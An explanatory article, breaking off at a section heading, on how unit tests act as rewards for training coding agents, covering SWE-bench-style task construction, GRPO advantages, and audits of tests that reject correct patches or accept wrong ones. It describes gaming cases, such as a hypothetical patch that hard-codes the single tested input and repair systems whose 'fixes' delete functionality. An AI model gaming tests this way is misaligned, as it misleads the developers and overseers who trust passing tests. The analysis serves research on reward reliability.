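# The reliability of unit tests as rewards for training coding agents

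## How a test suite becomes a reward

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands, and edit code in a software project. It finishes with a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove. Many developers now train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times, each attempt is scored, and an update makes the better-scoring attempts more likely in future. A training run takes thousands of attempts, so scoring has to be inexpensive and automatic. Most software projects already contain unit tests, which are short programs that run a piece of the code and compare its output with the expected output. Developers can easily reward the agent whenever its patch passes these tests. Using an automatic check to set the reward is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR).

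Some systems use rewards that don't require running tests. SWE-RL, for instance, rewards a patch for its textual similarity to a reference fix. But *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi et al., 2026), which reviewed more than fifty papers, concludes that running the tests is the most faithful reward for fixing problems in real repositories, because success there depends on whether the patch works. Tests are still an imperfect measure of whether a patch works, since most come from developers who wrote them to check their own particular fix, not to evaluate other people's. Some correct patches fail such tests and some wrong patches pass them, and in both cases the training update uses the wrong score.

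### One task, from issue to reward

The usual task format comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark, meaning a set of tasks for measuring models rather than training them. Its tasks come from GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's open-source code. Users report bugs or request features there in issues. A developer responds to an issue with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. Careful developers include tests in the same pull request. A merged pull request that resolves an issue and includes tests therefore provides a problem, a worked solution and a way to check other solutions.

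OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives one such issue, from the Python symbolic algebra library SymPy, as an example of a good task. A user had passed the string `(2*x)/(x-1)` to `kernS`, a function that turns text into an algebraic expression, and got an error because the function tried to read a variable, `kern`, before giving it a value. The issue contains only a title, the few lines of code that trigger the error, and the error.

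To turn this into a task, the builder of a collection splits the pull request in two. The changes to ordinary source files become the gold patch, the reference fix. The changes to test files become the tests, and in the SymPy case they come down to one new assertion:

`assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`

The builder also rolls the repository back to its state just before the pull request. The agent receives this snapshot and the text of the issue. It does not see the gold patch or the tests that will decide its reward, known as hidden tests.

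Running the tests before and after the gold patch (the developers' fix) sorts them into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the fix is in place; they are meant to show that a patch has solved the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times and are meant to catch patches that break something else. SWE-bench tasks have 9.1 fail-to-pass tests on average, but a few huge tasks inflate that figure, and 60% of tasks have exactly one. The median number of pass-to-pass tests is 51. In SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, the averages are 10 fail-to-pass tests and about 761 tests in all. A single test function can therefore determine whether an agent is judged to have solved the issue, however many other tests run.

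When the agent stops, a script applies its patch to the snapshot, runs both groups of tests and reads off the results. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, write the reward of a patch *p* on a task τ as

$$R_\tau(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if all fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass after applying } p \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The official SWE-bench protocol gives no partial credit. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that the protocol counts a partial fix, a fix that breaks an unrelated feature and an attempt that never produced a valid patch as the same result. An agent that fails one test out of 761 scores zero, as does an agent that did nothing.

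### How a task gets into a training collection

Reading tens of thousands of test suites by hand would take a huge amount of work, so collections use automatic checks to select tasks. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) requires that at least one test from the pull request fail before the gold patch is applied, that every failing test pass afterwards, and that every passing test still pass. Jimenez and colleagues required at least one fail-to-pass test and a project that installs and runs without errors. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) runs the full test suite on the original code, then with the new tests added, and then with both the tests and the fix added. It discards a pull request if any test passes in the second run and fails in the third. All of these checks compare the code without the gold patch to the code with it.

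Four training collections come up again and again, and they differ in who wrote the issues and the tests.

- SWE-Gym, from Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, has 2,438 tasks from 11 Python repositories, with issues and tests that people wrote.
- R2E-Gym, from Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, has over 8,100 tasks built from individual code changes; a model wrote the issues, and the tests come from the original change or, where it had none, from automatic generation.
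- SWE-smith, from Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, has about 50,000 tasks in which models or mechanical code transformations planted the bugs, models wrote the issues, and the tests are the ones the repository already had.
- SWE-rebench has 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories, with human issues and human tests, and a successor, *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), extends the method to 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages.

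SWE-smith reverses the admission check. Yang and colleagues start from working code, plant a bug, and keep it only if at least one test that used to pass now fails. About half of their candidate bugs survive. The fail-to-pass tests are whichever existing tests the bug breaks, so nobody wrote them with that bug in mind. However, the model that writes a SWE-smith issue gets the source of one failing test in its prompt, and Jain and colleagues also include the fail-to-pass tests in the prompt for writing their issues. This should narrow the gap between the behavior described in the issue and the behavior the tests check. Users, by contrast, typically write ordinary GitHub issues before the tests exist.

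The check evaluates the reward function on only two patches, the gold patch, which gets 1, and an empty patch, which gets 0. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this only that the reward is attainable. Other correct fixes may not receive it, and wrong patches may. The check doesn't cover the patches an agent will actually write. Pan and colleagues raise a related concern when they warn that there is no guarantee that the tests in their larger pool of unprocessed tasks can judge a solution's correctness. For a subset of tasks, they built working environments and confirmed that the gold patch passes more tests than the original code. This rules out tests that cannot run or do not react to the fix, but it cannot distinguish a good test from one that accepts only the developers' own version. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that flawed tests which a correct solution cannot pass would lead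 to "incorrectly penalizing the agent", and they attach a model's estimate of test quality to each task.

Even the results at the two points do not always reproduce. *SWT-Bench* (2024) re-ran the 2,294 tasks of SWE-bench and found 311 in which the gold patch failed some of its own tests or would not run cleanly. *TDD-Bench Verified* (2024) started from the 500 SWE-bench tasks that human annotators had vetted. It dropped 7 because the environment would not rebuild, and another 44 because the tests did not go from failing to passing or executed none of the lines the gold patch changed. These figures come from benchmarks, and some of the failures may reflect software environments that had changed since the original check.

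### From pass or fail to a training update

The simplest way to train on such rewards is to use them as a filter. Pan and colleagues had stronger models attempt SWE-Gym tasks, kept 491 trajectories (full records of an agent's steps, each ending in a patch) that passed the tests, and fine-tuned a smaller model to imitate them. Jain and colleagues did the same with 3,321 trajectories and Yang and colleagues with 5,016. This filter keeps wrong patches that pass the tests as examples to imitate and discards correct patches that fail.

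Reinforcement learning proper also uses the failures. A common algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of *G* attempts at the same task and converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse the attempt did than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}$$

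Suppose two patches pass in a group of eight, the size Zhang and colleagues use. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Each passing patch scores 0.75 above the mean and each failing patch scores 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing patch gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each failing patch gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The advantages in a group always add up to zero.

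(The exact values depend on a convention. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides by the group size inside the square root, as above. Dividing by *G* − 1 instead gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) draws attention to this choice, and also to the small constant that implementations add to the denominator, without which a group with equal rewards would mean dividing by zero. Such a group gives every attempt an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from it.)

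With 0-or-1 rewards, an attempt's advantage depends only on whether it passed and on the fraction *q* of its group that passed. A pass gets $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and a failure gets $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. Passes therefore have more influence on training when they are rare. A single pass in a group of eight gets +2.65, while each of seven passes gets +0.38.

The update then raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. For each token (a word or fragment of a word), the training objective takes the ratio of its probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that generated it, and multiplies this ratio by the advantage of the whole attempt. A clipping rule limits how much the objective can gain from changing this ratio in one step. The edit that fixed the bug gets the same advantage as the twenty commands before it. In the runs of Zhang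 and colleagues, an attempt may contain up to 80 tool calls, which all share one advantage that depends on a single binary result from the test log.

### Two ways for that bit to be wrong

Judging whether a reward is wrong requires a standard of correctness other than the tests. Zhang and colleagues call a patch correct if it resolves the problem as the task statement describes it and breaks no existing behaviour. A false negative is then a correct patch that the tests reject, and a false positive is a wrong patch that they accept.

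It is easy to construct both a false negative and a false positive for the SymPy task. Suppose the developers had moved the faulty lines of `kernS` into a new helper function and written their test to call the helper by name. An agent that correctly repaired `kernS` in place would fail the test, which would be a false negative. The actual test allows a false positive. A patch that checks whether the input is exactly the string `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and returns the right answer in that one case, satisfies the new assertion but leaves the bug in place for any other input that triggers it. An annotator working for OpenAI gave this test the best possible rating, but the rating scale covered only whether the tests reject valid solutions. Annotators had only a free-form comment in which to mention tests that are easy to game.

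When correctness is defined by the statement, a test can be useful to a project but wrong as a reward, which some developers may find odd. For example, a project can have good reasons to test the exact wording of a warning. But if the issue never gives the wording and the repository offers no way to infer it, the test separates patches by information the agent did not have. Zhang and colleagues count such a test as a sound regression test but a wrong reward. They do not count a test as a wrong reward if a careful reader of the repository could work out the requirement, such as a naming convention. Deciding which requirements can be inferred takes judgment, and this causes some of the disagreement between audits.

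Every test needs a test oracle, the part that states the expected result. In the SymPy assertion, it is the expression to the right of the double equals sign. Elaine Weyuker argued in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) that testers tend to assume an oracle is available, when for many programs none exists or applying one takes too much work. Barr, Harman and colleagues surveyed the decades of research that followed in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015). A unit test gets around the difficulty with little effort, because a developer only has to settle the right answer for a few inputs and write it down. But the oracle then covers only those inputs, and it can also include incidental details of the developer's answer.

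Research on automated program repair, which predates coding agents, showed that a search optimised against such oracles often produces patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug. In *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (2009), Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues described GenProg, an influential early system. It mutated a faulty program until it passed a suite in which some tests exposed the bug and others protected working features, now called fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. Qi, Long and colleagues later re-examined the patches reported for GenProg and two related systems. Their *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015) calls a patch "plausible" if it produces the right outputs on the whole test suite, and "correct" only if it fixes the defect. The overwhelming majority of the reported patches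 were incorrect and amounted to deleting functionality. The team also built a tool that could only delete functionality, and it found at least as many correct patches as the earlier systems. Reinforcement learning may make this problem worse, because a bad GenProg patch affected only one program, whereas GRPO changes the model, so whatever behaviour earned the reward can recur in later tasks.

Weak tests explain part of that poor record. The rest is a matter of base rates. Random mutations are very seldom correct fixes, so even if the tests stop most of the wrong ones, those that slip through can outnumber the right ones. It follows that two quantities which sound alike need separate names. The false positive rate is the share of wrong patches that pass. The other quantity is the share of passing patches that are wrong. If *c* is the share of all patches that are correct, *f* the false positive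 rate and *n* the false negative rate (the share of correct patches that fail), then

$$\text{share of passing patches that are wrong} = \frac{(1-c)\,f}{(1-c)\,f + c\,(1-n)}$$

Suppose a model writes 1,000 patches, and the tests reject 20% of the correct ones and pass 20% of the wrong ones. If 10% of the patches are correct, the tests reward 80 correct patches and 180 wrong ones, so 69% of the rewarded patches are wrong. If half are correct, the same tests reward 400 correct patches and 100 wrong ones, so 20% of the rewarded patches are wrong.

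| Correct patches among 1,000 | Correct and passing | Wrong and passing | Passing patches that are wrong | Failing patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 69% | 3% |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 20% | 20% |
| 900 | 720 | 20 | 3% | 69% |

The last column shows the reverse pattern. With the same tests, a weak model on hard tasks mostly risks undeserved rewards, while a strong model on easy tasks mostly risks undeserved zeros. Real error rates will not stay constant like this, because a better model also makes subtler mistakes, and tests are more likely to miss subtle mistakes than crude ones.

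Published figures often give the share of passing patches that are wrong. Zhang and colleagues, for example, report a share of about a quarter for one 9-billion-parameter model on one selection of SWE-Gym tasks. Converting that to a false positive rate would require knowing how many wrong patches the tests caught. For false negatives, auditors usually count tasks rather than patches, including any task whose tests would reject some correct patch, whether or not a model has written that patch.

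## Correct patches that developers' tests reject

A developer who fixes a bug usually writes the test with the finished fix at hand, so the test can call functions that the fix introduced and check for the exact text that it prints. After the maintainers merge both, the test runs only on that implementation and its later versions, so nobody finds out whether it would reject a different, correct fix for the same bug. If someone later renames a function and breaks the test, they update it in the same commit, which takes a minute.

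Nobody updates the tests in a training collection, so the agent loses the whole reward for any mismatch between its patch and the test. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) attributes overly strict tests to developers writing them to validate one specific change.

### What the tests require and the issue leaves out

The simplest mismatch is over a name. Zhang and colleagues found that the hidden test for iterative/dvc-3490, a SWE-Gym task from the data-versioning tool DVC, relies on a private method and a private flag that do not appear in the issue. These names are internal to the project, so developers can choose them freely and users don't need to know them.

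OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a similar case from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user wanted its diagram generator to read type hints. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that helper before any test runs. If the agent's patch has no function with this name, Python stops at the import and every test in the file fails, including tests that never use the helper.

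Tests can also reject correct patches by requiring exact strings. In pandas-dev/pandas-53409, the issue proposes deprecating a way of passing JSON text to the function `read_json`. It gives no wording for the warning, but the hidden test requires two particular sentences. Zhang and colleagues examined 48 attempts at this task from their training runs. Eight earned the reward, and another 15 failed only this test. When the team removed the check on the message, 11 of those 15 passed.

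Memory is a plausible explanation for how eight attempts reproduced the text without being shown it, since pandas is public and models train on public code. OpenAI found GPT-5.2 doing something similar on django-14725, where the tests need an `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning referred to Django adding such a parameter around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. A model can sometimes pass a test that rejects most correct patches, so a few passes do not show that the test is fair.

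Sometimes the issue leaves a decision open and the test accepts only the developers' choice. In scikit-learn-14520, a user noticed that a function ignored its `copy` argument and asked whether he was missing something. A patch could either make the argument work or deprecate it. The developers deprecated it, and a patch that made `copy` work would fail their test. OpenAI points out that the test requires a deprecation warning, in wording that the developers settled only after discussion in the pull request.

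The choice that gets a patch rejected can also be tiny. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from the vulnerability scanner Vuls in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks in several languages. People wrote out the benchmark's requirements and interfaces to prevent this kind of mismatch. The instructions were to fall back on an application's directory name. Two agent setups did so and reported `Sample.app`, but the test requires `Sample` because the gold patch also strips the suffix.

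In SWE-Gym, the most common cause is that the tests check behaviour the issue doesn't describe. A pull request often makes several changes, and its tests cover all of them. In getmoto/moto-5137, a task from a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, the issue is about splitting the results of `list_accounts_for_parent` into pages. One hidden test also requires paging for `list_organizational_units_for_parent`, which the issue doesn't mention. Of 40 training attempts that Zhang and colleagues examined, 30 failed only the test of this second function. OpenAI describes a similar case from SymPy, in which one pull request fixed three reported problems with the function `nthroot_mod`. The tests check all three fixes, but the task statement describes only one of the problems.

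A few tests contradict their task. Dan and colleagues discarded a task whose test supplies a `Document` where the stated interface takes an `Element`. Zhang and colleagues found three tasks in which a pass-to-pass test requires the behaviour that the agent is supposed to change. An agent will fail these tests if it follows the instructions closely, but might pass if it misreads them.

Of the SWE-Gym tasks that Zhang and colleagues fault, about half involve behaviour beyond the issue. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appear in about a fifth (a task can have several causes). Human annotators found a more even mix. For *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) had two people label all 2,438 SWE-Gym tasks for mismatches between pull request and issue. They found extra scope in 17.6% of tasks, unstated literal values in 15.9%, and issue descriptions completed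 or changed only in later discussion in 14.0%. In SWE-bench Verified, which annotators had already screened, Wang and colleagues found unstated literals in only 0.2% of tasks but extra scope in 4.4%. Exact strings are probably easier to spot because they appear in the test, whereas noticing extra scope requires working out what the whole pull request was for.

### Flaky tests and broken environments

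A correct patch can also fail because a test is flaky, meaning that it gives different results on the same code. A test can be flaky because it depends on timing, random values or a network connection, for instance. Since every test has to pass, even rare failures matter when there are many tests. If each of 761 tests, the average in SWE-Gym, failed by chance once in 10,000 runs, independently of the others, about 7% of correct patches (1 − 0.9999⁷⁶¹) would get no reward.

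The measured rates are lower, at least on a well-maintained benchmark. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, re-ran 1,929 recorded evaluations of patches on SWE-bench Verified tasks, three times each with normal computing power and three times with very little. Only 2 gave mixed results in the normal runs, both on one task from the documentation tool Sphinx. Cutting the computing power changed the majority result for only those two.

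Changes in the environment had a larger effect. In 23 cases (1.19%), the new result consistently differed from the recorded one. Nine of these came from tests that fetch a web address, which the isolated re-run could not reach. Seven followed a revision of the list of required tests. The other seven have no known cause and did not recur on a second machine. Rebuilding the software images changed 16 majority results (0.83%). These figures count changes in either direction, so they do not measure how often tests reject correct patches, and they cover only three repositories. Less carefully screened collections may do worse, since some gold patches in the original SWE-bench failed their own tests.

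There are only rough indications of how often tests outside benchmarks are flaky. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) scanned open-source tests for code patterns that often cause flakiness. In human-written tests, it found non-deterministic calls at a rate of 3.1% and file access at 3.5%, but many tests with these patterns are stable.

A grading script can also reject a correct patch because of how it runs the tests or reads their results. Dan and colleagues found 16 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in which the list of fail-to-pass tests names a whole file, so one unrelated or flaky failure in that file causes a correct patch to fail. In another task, a test was skipped because security software was missing, and the script counted the skip as a failure. They classified 247 of the 731 tasks as having defects in the grading setup or environment, but that count doesn't measure how many correct patches had failed.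 For 223 of the 247, the only task-specific repair was to grading files, often to run fewer irrelevant tests.

The grading environment can also systematically favour the developers' fix, known as the gold patch. Some systems grade patches without network access, so that agents cannot download the answer, and rely on a store of the software packages that the gold patch needs. A correct patch that needs a different version of a package then fails to build. Ding and colleagues reconstructed such a store for 11 tasks in the Go language, and the gold patch passed on all of them. The setup rejected six of 15 other patches that the benchmark had accepted. Those six came from four different models, and all of them passed once their own packages were available. The researchers picked these tasks because they expected trouble, so this rejection rate doesn't show how common the problem is. A simpler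 offline setting rejected none of 59 accepted Go patches that it could have affected.

### The audit of SWE-Gym

The most detailed count of false negatives in a training collection comes from Zhang and colleagues (November 2026). They first removed tasks with broken environments, flaky fail-to-pass tests or misleading statements, which left 2,001 tasks to judge. Their figures therefore exclude most of the failures described above under flaky tests and environments.

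Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol each rated whether any assertion in the fail-to-pass tests could reject a correct patch. The models received the issue, the test code, the gold patch and the relevant parts of the repository, but not how often anyone had solved the task. If neither model flagged an assertion, the task was cleared. Otherwise, coding agents from both model families each wrote a "witness", a patch that follows the issue but differs from the gold patch in the suspect detail, and ran the tests on it. For getmoto/moto-4846, where the test requires the exact error message "No policy is associated with the given resource.", the witnesses raised the right kind of error with a different message, and failed.

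A task counts as faulty only if its tests reject a witness and the family that wrote the witness rates it a reasonable reading of the issue. The two families also reviewed each other's witnesses and debated the case on 374 tasks, mostly because the ratings differed or were unsure. This cleared 171 tasks.

The audit found 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks (55%) faulty. Both families upheld 963 of these verdicts (48% of all tasks), and only one family upheld the other 128.

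Running the witnesses proves that the tests are sensitive to the detail in question, but whether a witness is a correct fix remains a model's judgment, and for most tasks each family judged only its own witness. It is somewhat reassuring that 98.3% of the witnesses pass every pass-to-pass test, and that in 810 tasks witnesses from both families fail the same test. But two models can make the same mistake, such as accepting too many readings as reasonable.

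That makes the human checks important, but they are small. Two of the paper's authors, without seeing the audit's verdicts, each looked at 75 assertions and decided whether the issue or the repository settles what the assertion checks. Of the 45 assertions that the audit had flagged, both found 33 unsettled. These were all 8 from tasks that the base model never solved and 25 of the 37 from tasks that it sometimes solved. Of the 30 unflagged assertions, one annotator found 3 unsettled and the other found 1. The two annotators agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement).

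On sometimes-solved tasks, the humans jointly supported about two thirds of the flags, but with only 37 items the 95% interval runs from roughly 51% to 80%. Eight out of eight is encouraging, but the sample is very small. The audit seems to miss few faulty tasks. When Zhang and colleagues put 79 randomly chosen cleared tasks through the full procedure, they found two faulty ones, one of them based on the verdict of a single family.

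The labels of Wang and colleagues allow a larger comparison, and their annotators had no part in this audit. The audit found problems in 82% of the 726 tasks they had marked as having tests or patches that went beyond the issue, and in 37% of 1,149 others. Their overall rate for SWE-Gym, 44.3%, also includes tasks whose pull requests were defective or followed up on earlier ones, and the tests for those tasks don't necessarily reject correct patches.

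Faulty tests are more common in the tasks that models fail. Zhang and colleagues gave a 9-billion-parameter model eight attempts at each task and drew a training sample of 512 tasks, leaving out those that it always solved. Of the 77 tasks in the sample that the model never solved, 57 (74%) are faulty, compared with 85 of the 435 that it sometimes solved (20%). These figures exclude tasks that the team could repair by adding the missing requirement to the issue. Faulty tasks make up 28% of the sample, compared with 55% of the collection. The sample's share is lower partly because the team limited never-solved tasks to 15% of the sample, although they made up 54% of the pool it came from.

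| What counts as faulty | Never-solved tasks | Sometimes-solved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Main definition | 74% | 20% |
| Repaired tasks included | 83% | 28% |
| Only verdicts upheld by both families | 68% | 13% |
| Main definition, tasks with one fail-to-pass test | 62% | 12% |
| Main definition, tasks with four or more | 83% | 32% |
| Marked by the annotators of Wang and colleagues (larger pool) | 61% | 21% |

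The gap remains under every definition tried. The number of tests doesn't fully explain it, although tasks with more tests do have more faults. The models also couldn't have inferred a fault from a low pass rate, because they never saw the pass rates. However, whether a task counts as never solved does depend on the model attempting it and its budget. When the team gave the never-solved tasks in the larger pool 16 more attempts with a larger budget, 79% of those that stayed unsolved were faulty, compared with 34% of those solved at least once.

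These rates are for tasks, not patches, so Zhang and colleagues also checked how often the suspect assertions decided whether a patch passed. They disabled the suspect assertions they could and re-ran the tests on 3,613 failed attempts at the sample's 142 faulty tasks, and 19.5% passed. The true share is higher, because the team could not mechanically disable 104 of the 221 suspect assertions. But not every patch that passes the remaining tests is correct.

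### OpenAI's two audits

In OpenAI's 2024 screening of SWE-bench, annotators flagged 61.1% of 1,699 tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. Three people rated each task and the harshest rating counted, so OpenAI called the process likely overzealous. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are among those that passed the screening.

In February 2026 OpenAI re-examined 138 of these 500 tasks, all of which had passed the earlier screening by three annotators under a strict rule. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. They found material problems in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% the tests enforce implementation details that the description doesn't give, in 18.8% they check functionality beyond the description, and 5.1% have other problems.

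The 59.4% rate applies to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, not to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. OpenAI chose those tasks because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct patches are one cause of such failures, so the sample was bound to contain a higher share of faulty tests than the rest of the benchmark. If the 362 unaudited tasks had no faults, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. The real rate is higher, but the audit doesn't show by how much.

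Wang and colleagues labeled all 500 tasks, using their own definition of a mismatch, and found one in 13.6% of them. The rate varied with which tasks were selected. It was 41.2% among the 34 tasks that none of 131 agents on the public leaderboard had solved, compared with 5.7% among those that more than 100 agents had solved.

For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI started from all 731 public tasks, so its estimate does apply to the benchmark. An automatic filter used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks for review. In one review, investigator agents ran code and searched the repositories, and a researcher made the final decision. This found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task, and they found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter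 had passed.

The 30% includes tasks whose tests are too weak, so it is not a rate of false negatives. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection AI, give a closer figure. They reviewed all 731 tasks for the benchmark's second version and repaired or retired 141 because the instructions left out requirements and 15 because the instructions contradicted the tests, together 21% of the benchmark. Written requirements evidently help less than one would hope. The people who write them have to notice everything that the tests assume, and they are looking at the same fix as the test's author.

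### Fair regression tests and wrong rewards

The test in pandas-53409 is a fair regression test. It checks a warning that tells users how to change their code, and it catches anyone who garbles the wording by accident. It becomes a wrong reward only when someone pairs it with an issue that doesn't contain the wording. Zhang and colleagues fixed a similar mismatch in moto-4846 by leaving the test alone and adding one sentence with the required message to the issue. The base model then passed in seven of eight attempts, up from zero.

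Any count of faulty tasks therefore depends on how much the agent should work out for itself, and auditors set different standards for this. Zhang and colleagues accept a test of behaviour that the instructions leave out if the repository makes that behaviour clear. Dan and colleagues wanted the instructions to state every behaviour that the gold patch adds and a hidden test checks. Wang and colleagues call an issue incomplete only if a maintainer had to ask for more information, reasoning that a model is unlikely to guess what puzzled an expert on the project.

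Guessing well is arguably part of the job, since users write vague issues. This argument is fair for the second function in the moto task, because a thoughtful engineer might have added paging to both functions without being told. It is much weaker for a private method name or a two-sentence warning, because no amount of thought would lead an engineer to the developers' version, and a colleague would have asked.

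Some cases remain unresolved even after close review. In Project-MONAI/MONAI-2454, from a medical imaging library, a user reported that `ToTensor()` adds a dimension to arrays that should have none. He traced the problem to a NumPy function and demonstrated it by calling that function on the integer 2. The hidden test checks both arrays and the integer 5, so a patch that repairs only arrays fails. Two model families reached different assessments of the case, and debate didn't resolve the disagreement. In one assessment, the report was about arrays and the integer check goes beyond it. In the other, the user had named the underlying cause and shown it on an integer, so a patch that leaves integers broken hasn't fixed the problem.

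## Wrong patches that developers' tests accept

Before a project adopts a developer's fix, the developer and the maintainer who approves it have usually both read it. The tests only have to confirm that the fix works on the reported case and catch later changes that break it. Nobody reads an agent's patch before it is rewarded, so the tests would have to expose every mistake the agent might make, including mistakes the test writer never thought of.

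*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) divides the weaknesses in such tests into two kinds. A coverage gap is code that the patch affects but no test runs. A semantic blind spot is code that tests run, but with inputs or assertions too weak to reveal the fault.

### Code that no test runs

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a simple coverage gap in sympy-20801, a task from SWE-bench Verified. One agent's patch tries to catch an exception called `SympifyError`, but nothing in the code defines that name. Python looks up the name only when an exception occurs at that point. No test causes one there, so the patch passes, although it would crash the first time one occurred.

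A coverage gap can also be some distance from the lines the agent edits. The Django task django-11276 is about `escape()`, which replaces special characters with HTML codes, but the developers also changed `urlize()`, which has to turn those codes back into characters. *Probe to Generate* (2026) reports that the task's tests check only the output of `escape()` and never run `urlize()`. A patch that changes `escape()` alone therefore passes. Rajan (2026) found in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* that such a patch leaves `urlize()` unable to decode the new code for an apostrophe.

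Some coverage gaps come from the grading script. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed, even if other files in the repository test the same code. In django-13279, an agent's patch encoded session data in a way that was incompatible with Django's existing `_legacy_decode` function. The project had a test that would have caught this, but SWE-bench didn't run it. Three agents had produced 877 patches that passed tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Wang, Pradel and Liu ran every test file in each repository on these patches, leaving out flaky tests and tests of coding style, and found that 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the gold patch passes.

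### Code that runs without revealing the fault

Running the remaining test files can't help if no developer wrote the needed test. In django-10973, the agent has to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be a string. The gold patch converts the password with `str()`. The test runs this line, so a coverage tool would count it as tested, but the test's password, `'secret'`, is already a string. Yu, Cao and colleagues found 25 agent patches that leave out the conversion and still pass the test.

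They count all 25 as wrong. This seems a little harsh, since the issue as they summarise it doesn't mention passwords of other types.

The fault in sympy-22714 is clearer. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates. A user reported that it also rejected ordinary coordinates when automatic evaluation was off. One agent's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off. This fixes the reported error and passes the tests, but SymPy now wrongly accepts imaginary coordinates when evaluation is off. A test would have to try that case to catch the patch.

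Coverage gaps are fairly easy to find because a tool can list the lines that no test runs. Since no tool can list the inputs that the tests should have tried, researchers take patches that pass the tests and look for inputs on which the patches misbehave.

### Comparing a patch with the gold patch

The oldest method of finding wrong patches is to read them. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches from one early agent, SWE-agent with GPT-4, in which 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests. Reading patches is slow and has to be repeated for each new agent.

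Wang, Pradel and Liu automated most of the search with PatchDiff, a tool that looks for tests whose results differ between an agent's patch and the gold patch (differential testing). PatchDiff first runs the project's own tests and records the functions they call directly to reach the changed code. Because developers wrote tests that call these functions, they probably have firm expectations of them. For up to ten such functions, a language model reads both patches with the surrounding code and writes tests meant to pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff runs each of these tests 20 times with each patch and keeps it only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

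PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 passing patches (29.6%). Most of the 260 passed the developers' tests even when every test file was included. Two general-purpose test generators were also tried on 133 of the patches and found no differences, while PatchDiff found one for 56 of the 133.

The researchers then examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 fix the issue but break something else, as in sympy-22714. Another 6 fix only part of the problem. For example, a scikit-learn user reported an error caused by a setting that may be any fraction between 0 and 1, and one agent's patch still fails for some fractions. In 3, the agent made a harmful, unrelated change, such as repeating a line so that a list contained duplicates. The last 2 contain plain coding errors like the undefined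 exception name.

From this sample, Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches are wrong. They apply the sample's share of wrong patches, 22 in 77, to the 260 patches, which gives about 74. They then add 23 patches that failed the developers' other tests but for which PatchDiff had found no difference, for a total of about 97 out of 877. The estimate counts the 51 undecided patches as acceptable. If all of them were wrong, it would be 31%.

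### Why a different result can be acceptable

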